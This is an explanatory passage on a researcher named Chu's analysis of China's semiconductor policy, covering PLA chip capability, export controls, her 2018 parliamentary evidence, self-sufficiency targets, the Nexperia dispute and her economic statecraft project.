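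Chu's claim is likewise about a capability. Showing intent would require evidence that the PLA planned such attacks, and showing that an attack had happened would require an altered chip that investigators could trace to China. Her references include engineering surveys of how Trojans work and how to detect them, which are good evidence that the attack is technically possible. The claim that the PLA has become better at it is an inference from China's general progress in making chips. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is less direct than the evidence that Chinese military electronics have improved.

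The same progress also has a defensive use. Chinese military engineers were writing about quality checks on imported components as early as 1996, and the PLA has less to fear from changes made abroad if it buys more of its chips at home. Some of what looks to Washington like preparation for an attack could therefore be defensive, and a new chip factory would help with both attack and defense.

### The effect on relations between the three governments

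Export policy most clearly shows the last step in Chu's argument, that a stronger PLA changes security relations. After adding SMIC to the Entity List, Washington added Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's largest maker of flash memory, in 2022, according to RSIS. The USCC reports that American controls have expanded substantially but are difficult to enforce. It adds that international agreements on such controls mainly cover existing military technologies and do little to prevent the development of new ones. This leaves a gap for civilian chip technology that is put to military use only later.

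These measures are good evidence that governments believe in the connection Chu describes, but weaker evidence that the military balance has shifted, because Washington also had commercial and technological reasons to hold back Chinese chipmakers. The best-known sign of SMIC's progress since the article was a civilian product, Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. Taipei Times (2023) reported that SMIC's shares had gained 22 percent since the phone's release in late August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, maintained that China could not make such chips "at scale".

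The controls have probably also increased the pressure on Taiwan. In April 2026 Taiwan's National Security Bureau reported that China was using front companies and covert channels to recruit engineers and obtain know-how and restricted equipment, to get around international restrictions. Tom's Hardware, which covered the report, put SMIC at least two generations behind TSMC. Blanchard and Lee (2026), in *China Targets Taiwan's Chip Tech to Evade Global 'Containment'*, note that the bureau also accused Beijing of military intimidation and other "hybrid threats". The bureau is a party to the dispute, but its account of the motive is plausible, because the less equipment China can buy legally, the more it stands to gain from hiring engineers who can get the most out of what it has.

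## Evidence to Parliament, talks and current research on chip policy

On March 28, 2018, Chu told the House of Lords Select Committee on International Relations that a strong domestic chip industry could help China's armed forces. Her article on the PLA's chip supply appeared five years later. She gave evidence alongside Raffaello Pantucci of the Royal United Services Institute, a defense think tank, and Kathryn Rand of the Great Britain China Centre, a public body attached to the Foreign Office. The transcript is part of the committee's *UK Foreign Policy in Changed World Conditions* (2018). Most of the session was about China's rise, its foreign investments and the South China Sea. Chu discussed technology at length in only one answer, although a biographical note in Jesus College, Cambridge's *China's pursuit of semiconductor independence* describes her evidence as being on emerging technologies.

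### Technology and the military balance in 2018

Baroness Coussins asked how China's growing technological capacity was affecting its political and military power, whether the technology was foreign or homegrown. Chu pointed to semiconductors and quantum technology. Because chips are dual-use, she said, the Chinese government's drive to build a domestic industry could improve the PLA's conventional and unconventional capabilities. The Pentagon had identified quantum technology as one of the most important emerging technologies, and Chu thought that heavy state investment, combined with resources from the civilian economy, gave China a chance to lead in it.

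In 2018 Chu judged that the United States still led China militarily, in quantum technology and in artificial intelligence, and she credited its strong private sector. But she saw potential for China to overtake it, and said "a very important shift in the balance of power" was likely if that happened.

That forecast is cautious. It is also hard to test because Chu did not say how large a Chinese lead would have to be, or whether a lead in one field would be enough. A country can also lead in research but be slow to turn the results into weapons. Earlier in the session, she had told Lord Hannay that China was already an important global economic power, but that its military capability was far behind America's despite the world's second-largest defense budget. She added that Chinese policymakers knew the PLA would need a long time to catch up.

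Coussins had invited the witnesses to talk about imported technology, but Chu spoke only about what Beijing was doing at home. She did not mention Taiwan, one of China's main sources of such technology and the subject of a book she had written. She may have been short of time, as the chairman had just warned that the session was running over.

### The economic restraints on war

The chairman, Lord Howell, asked whether China would be satisfied with the waters it claimed or would go on provoking its neighbors, for example Japan over the Senkaku Islands. Chu called her reply an educated guess. She saw no sign that Beijing would become less assertive. It had ignored a 2016 ruling from The Hague against its claims in the South China Sea and gone on to militarize artificial islands there. She expected tensions to rise in the short term and hoped for negotiations later.

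She nevertheless thought that China's leaders, if rational, would hesitate to start a war with the United States or its allies. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and their economies had become so closely connected that open conflict would mean "mutually assured destruction in economic terms". She argued that the Communist Party could hardly risk that, because sustained growth is the main source of its legitimacy.

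In her book on the chip industry, Chu treats the same kind of connection as a source of insecurity for all three governments. The two views are compatible, since a country that would suffer badly without its foreign suppliers has reason both to avoid war and to feel exposed. But this restraint on war, like the silicon shield, weakens as China builds up its own supply.

The argument also depends on the party valuing growth more than territory. That is easier to believe of the uninhabited islands Chu was asked about than of Taiwan.

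Dependence on foreign supply came up again when the committee discussed the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of infrastructure and investment abroad. Pantucci had stressed its economic purposes. Chu added that China imports much of its oil through the Malacca Strait, a narrow passage that a hostile power could try to control in wartime, and that this helps explain China's energy deals in Central Asia and elsewhere. She also cited Chinese scholars who saw the initiative as a response to President Obama's "pivot" to Asia. They argued that China had to look for influence outside East Asia because the United States was strengthening its alliances there.

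### Her advice to Britain

Time had run out when the chairman asked what Britain should do in response. Chu replied that Britain saw China as a golden opportunity after Brexit, but that officials who took human rights and international law seriously should remember that China was also an authoritarian state. She said Britain had to decide whether it was still relevant in the Asia-Pacific. If it was, it would need a wide range of tools for dealing with China "in a nuanced way".

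She did not name any of the tools, though her research would have suggested at least one, screening Chinese investment in British chip companies. Britain used that tool in November 2022, when it ordered the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia to sell most of a plant in Newport, Wales. Rand was a little more concrete and wanted Britain to work out its interests and tell China its red lines, rather than respond to one flash point after another.

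### China's plans for self-reliance

Chu has said more about chip policy in her talks and comments to the press. In August 2019, she commented on an earlier Chinese failure for the South China Morning Post's *How China is still paying the price for squandering its chance*. The US government had put Huawei on a trade blacklist three months before. In the 1990s, the Chinese government spent 2 billion yuan on a chip plant for a state-owned company, Huajing. The American firm Lucent supplied the manufacturing technology and a library of designs, but Huajing's engineers did not know what to design and ended up copying chips already on the market.

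"Reverse engineering unfortunately does not lead to technological innovation," Chu told the newspaper, adding that it takes time to develop skilled people. Her book also emphasizes people. Jackson Hu, a former chief executive of the Taiwanese foundry UMC, made much the same point in the article, saying that China had wrongly believed equipment was all it needed.

In a lecture at Jesus College in November 2021, Chu said China still relied heavily on chips and equipment from the United States, East Asia and the European Union. The dependence was partly mutual, because foreign chip companies badly wanted to sell to China.

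She returned to Jesus College, Cambridge, on February 28, 2024, for a roundtable with Douglas Fuller of Copenhagen Business School, who studies Chinese technology policy, and Mathieu Duchâtel of the Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank. The college's summary, *China and the global semiconductor industry*, outlines her talk. She began with 2014 guidelines for bringing every part of China's chip industry to an advanced world level by 2030. Made in China 2025, a 2015 industrial plan, set a target of 70 percent domestic production by 2025. An innovation strategy followed in 2016, aimed at a technological revolution that Chu located at the intersection of AI, data, telecommunications and chips. The summary describes it as the largest commitment any government has made to a single industrial goal.

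Tiffert (2023), in a Hoover Institution list of China's chip policies, explains that the 70 percent target was a share of the chips China consumes, with an interim goal of 40 percent by 2020.

Chu counted three major rounds of state funding for leading chip companies between 2014 and 2023. Tiffert puts the first national fund at about $20 billion and the second, from 2019, at about $32 billion. The third provided more than 344 billion yuan ($47.1 billion), more than the first two combined, according to the Economics Observatory, a British website where researchers explain economic questions. That dollar amount is slightly less than the total of Tiffert's figures for the first two, probably in part because the yuan has weakened since the first fund.

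Chu also said that in 2022 China stepped up its efforts to replace imports, in response to tighter American-led export controls. By her own chronology, China's main plans were already years old, so the controls added urgency to an existing policy. The Economics Observatory similarly says that American measures against the telecoms companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019 turned a commercial weakness into a matter of national security.

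She concluded that China had increased its share of the world's manufacturing capacity but still lagged in technology, efficiency and sustainability, and faced an "uphill battle" for self-reliance. Fuller was more positive, calling the policy "quite successful" and saying that China could now make 5-nanometer chips despite the controls.

### How far China has got

Whether Chu or Fuller was closer to the truth depends on whether one measures the share of its chips a country makes itself or how advanced those chips are. A country could make most of the chips it uses and still have to import the best ones, or it could make a few very advanced chips at great expense and import almost everything else.

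China has almost certainly missed its target for the domestic share of the chips it uses. In 2019 the South China Morning Post put that share at 16 percent, a year before the 40 percent goal fell due. As the 2025 deadline approached, the Economics Observatory thought China was unlikely to reach 70 percent. It also cited a projection by the market research firm TrendForce of 50 percent self-sufficiency by 2025. That projection may not refer to finished chips, since the article goes straight on to discuss the processes for which China can largely supply its own equipment, such as cleaning and etching wafers.

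This measure has another problem. Jimmy Goodrich, then at the Semiconductor Industry Association, told the South China Morning Post that more than half of the chips that enter China leave again, because China assembles so many of the world's phones and computers. The association's members want to keep selling to China, but his point is fair. If China needed only enough chips for its own people and armed forces, it would be closer to self-reliance than the official measure suggests.

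China has done better on output. It made 16 percent of the world's chips in 2022, the third-largest share, according to an Economics Observatory article. One projection is that it will have 21 percent of world manufacturing capacity by 2030. The same article puts China's market share at only 7 percent, up from 5 percent in 2020. It does not explain the difference, but the lower figure probably covers only sales by Chinese companies, since Samsung, TSMC and other foreign companies also own factories in China.

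Fuller's claim matters most for technical level. Chipmakers label each generation of technology in nanometers, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. In 2019 SMIC had just begun to make 14-nanometer chips, while TSMC and Samsung were making 7-nanometer chips and preparing to make 5-nanometer ones. The South China Morning Post counted this as a gap of three generations, or at least six years. By the end of August 2023, six months before the roundtable, Huawei was selling the Mate 60 Pro with a 7-nanometer SMIC chip.

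Fuller's figure of 5 nanometers may have been premature. The Economics Observatory later credited China only with 7-nanometer "prototype" chips, but that word understates a chip in a phone that people could buy. Being able to make a chip also doesn't mean being able to make it cheaply in large numbers. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, out of China. A foundry without them has to repeat steps on older machines, which raises costs and usually produces more faulty chips. This is presumably part of what Chu meant by efficiency. In April 2026 Tom's Hardware still put SMIC at least two generations behind TSMC, so the gap seems to have narrowed only slightly, if at all, since 2019.

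Chinese factories also need foreign machines for several other steps, including measurement and ion implantation, which changes the electrical properties of the silicon. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose 93 percent in the third quarter of 2023, to $8.75 billion. Some of that was probably stockpiling before new restrictions took effect, because China could not yet make the equipment itself.

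Chu was right that self-reliance is a very demanding goal, and Fuller was right that the policy had achieved a good deal under pressure. Fuller's opinion carries extra weight because he had been skeptical. In 2019 he told the South China Morning Post that China would probably build too many plants and have too few qualified people to run them. Overbuilding is still a concern, as the Economics Observatory reports redundant local projects and a possible glut of older chips.

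A glut would hurt competitors as well as China. Chin argues that China deliberately built its strength in older chips through sustained investment in a low-margin business where Western capacity has shrunk. A policy can therefore increase other countries' reliance on China even if it fails to make China self-reliant, a success that a self-sufficiency target does not measure.

### Remarks on AI and on Taiwan's chips as a deterrent

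Chu has said little about AI in public. Her clearest comment was in 2018, when she said the United States was ahead. In 2024 she mentioned AI only as one of the technologies in China's innovation strategy. *Sino-U.S. geo-political competition, high-tech cold war and their implications* (2019), a University of Southampton notice about her appearance at the financial industry conference Sibos, lists "artificial intelligence and security" as one of her research areas, but her current staff profile does not.

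Chu does not appear to have published a view in English on controls on AI chips in particular, or on whether Taiwan's chip industry deters a Chinese attack. The closest evidence comes from a panel she joined at the Budapest Forum in September 2025. *Markets under pressure*, a summary by Political Capital, the Hungarian institute behind the event, describes Taiwan as strategically vital to the world economy because it makes most of the most advanced chips. But the summary lists the panel's conclusions jointly, without attributing them to individual speakers, and Taiwan's economic importance does not necessarily make it safe. Chu's 2018 argument about the economic cost of war could support the idea that the chip industry acts as a "silicon shield" against attack, but she did not apply it to Taiwan's chips.

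### The project on economic statecraft

Chu's current research compares how the United States, China and Taiwan use economic statecraft in the chip industry. Economic statecraft is a state's use of economic tools, such as subsidies, export controls and investment rules, for strategic ends. The Chiang Ching-kuo Foundation is funding the project with 78,000 euros from July 2025 to June 2028, according to the University of Southampton.

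The best-known American example is the export controls on SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers. Other researchers are also asking how well these controls work. Tsering (2025), in *China's Semiconductor Conundrum*, reports on a talk on this question by Megha Shrivastava, a visiting scholar at a defense institute in Taipei.

China used a similar tool in the autumn of 2025. On September 30 the Dutch government took temporary control of the Dutch arm of Nexperia, the company that had owned the Newport plant, because the government feared that Nexperia's Chinese parent company was moving sensitive operations out of Europe. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which tests and packages chips for cars. Chin reports that manufacturers in Germany and Central Europe ran short of chips within days. In November the Dutch suspended their order, and China lifted its export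 ban soon afterwards.

Taiwan has a licensing rule for Huawei and SMIC, which TechInsights dates to June 14, 2025 and sees as a further step toward American policy. Wu and LaMattina report in *What New Chip Rules Could Mean for Taiwan Firms* that Taiwan is considering stricter controls on AI chips bound for China.

Chu asks why each government pursues strategic goals through chips, how its methods work at home and abroad, and what makes them more or less effective. Separating home from abroad is useful because the same government often acts in both. China, for instance, directs its investment funds at its own companies but aimed the Nexperia ban at Europe. She plans to use mixed methods, which normally means combining interviews or documents with statistics, and to draw on both security studies and international political economy, the study of how politics and markets affect each other.

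Effectiveness will be the hardest part to establish. The Nexperia ban looks like a success because the Dutch backed down within two months, but Chin also credits diplomacy. American controls have kept the best machines out of China, but according to Chu they have also led Beijing to put more effort into replacing imports. Whether these controls have worked depends partly on how long one waits to judge them.

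The three cases also influence one another. At the 2024 roundtable, Duchâtel said that Taiwan's chip industry had been happy to build separate supply chains for China and for the rest of the world, until it lost Huawei as a customer and Taiwan chose to support American policy. If Taiwan's controls largely follow Washington's, they are not a separate test of whether such controls work. Chu may learn more from them about motives, because Taiwan gave up a large customer and is still China's neighbour.

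The project had no publications listed on its University of Southampton page in August 2026, a little over a year into the grant.
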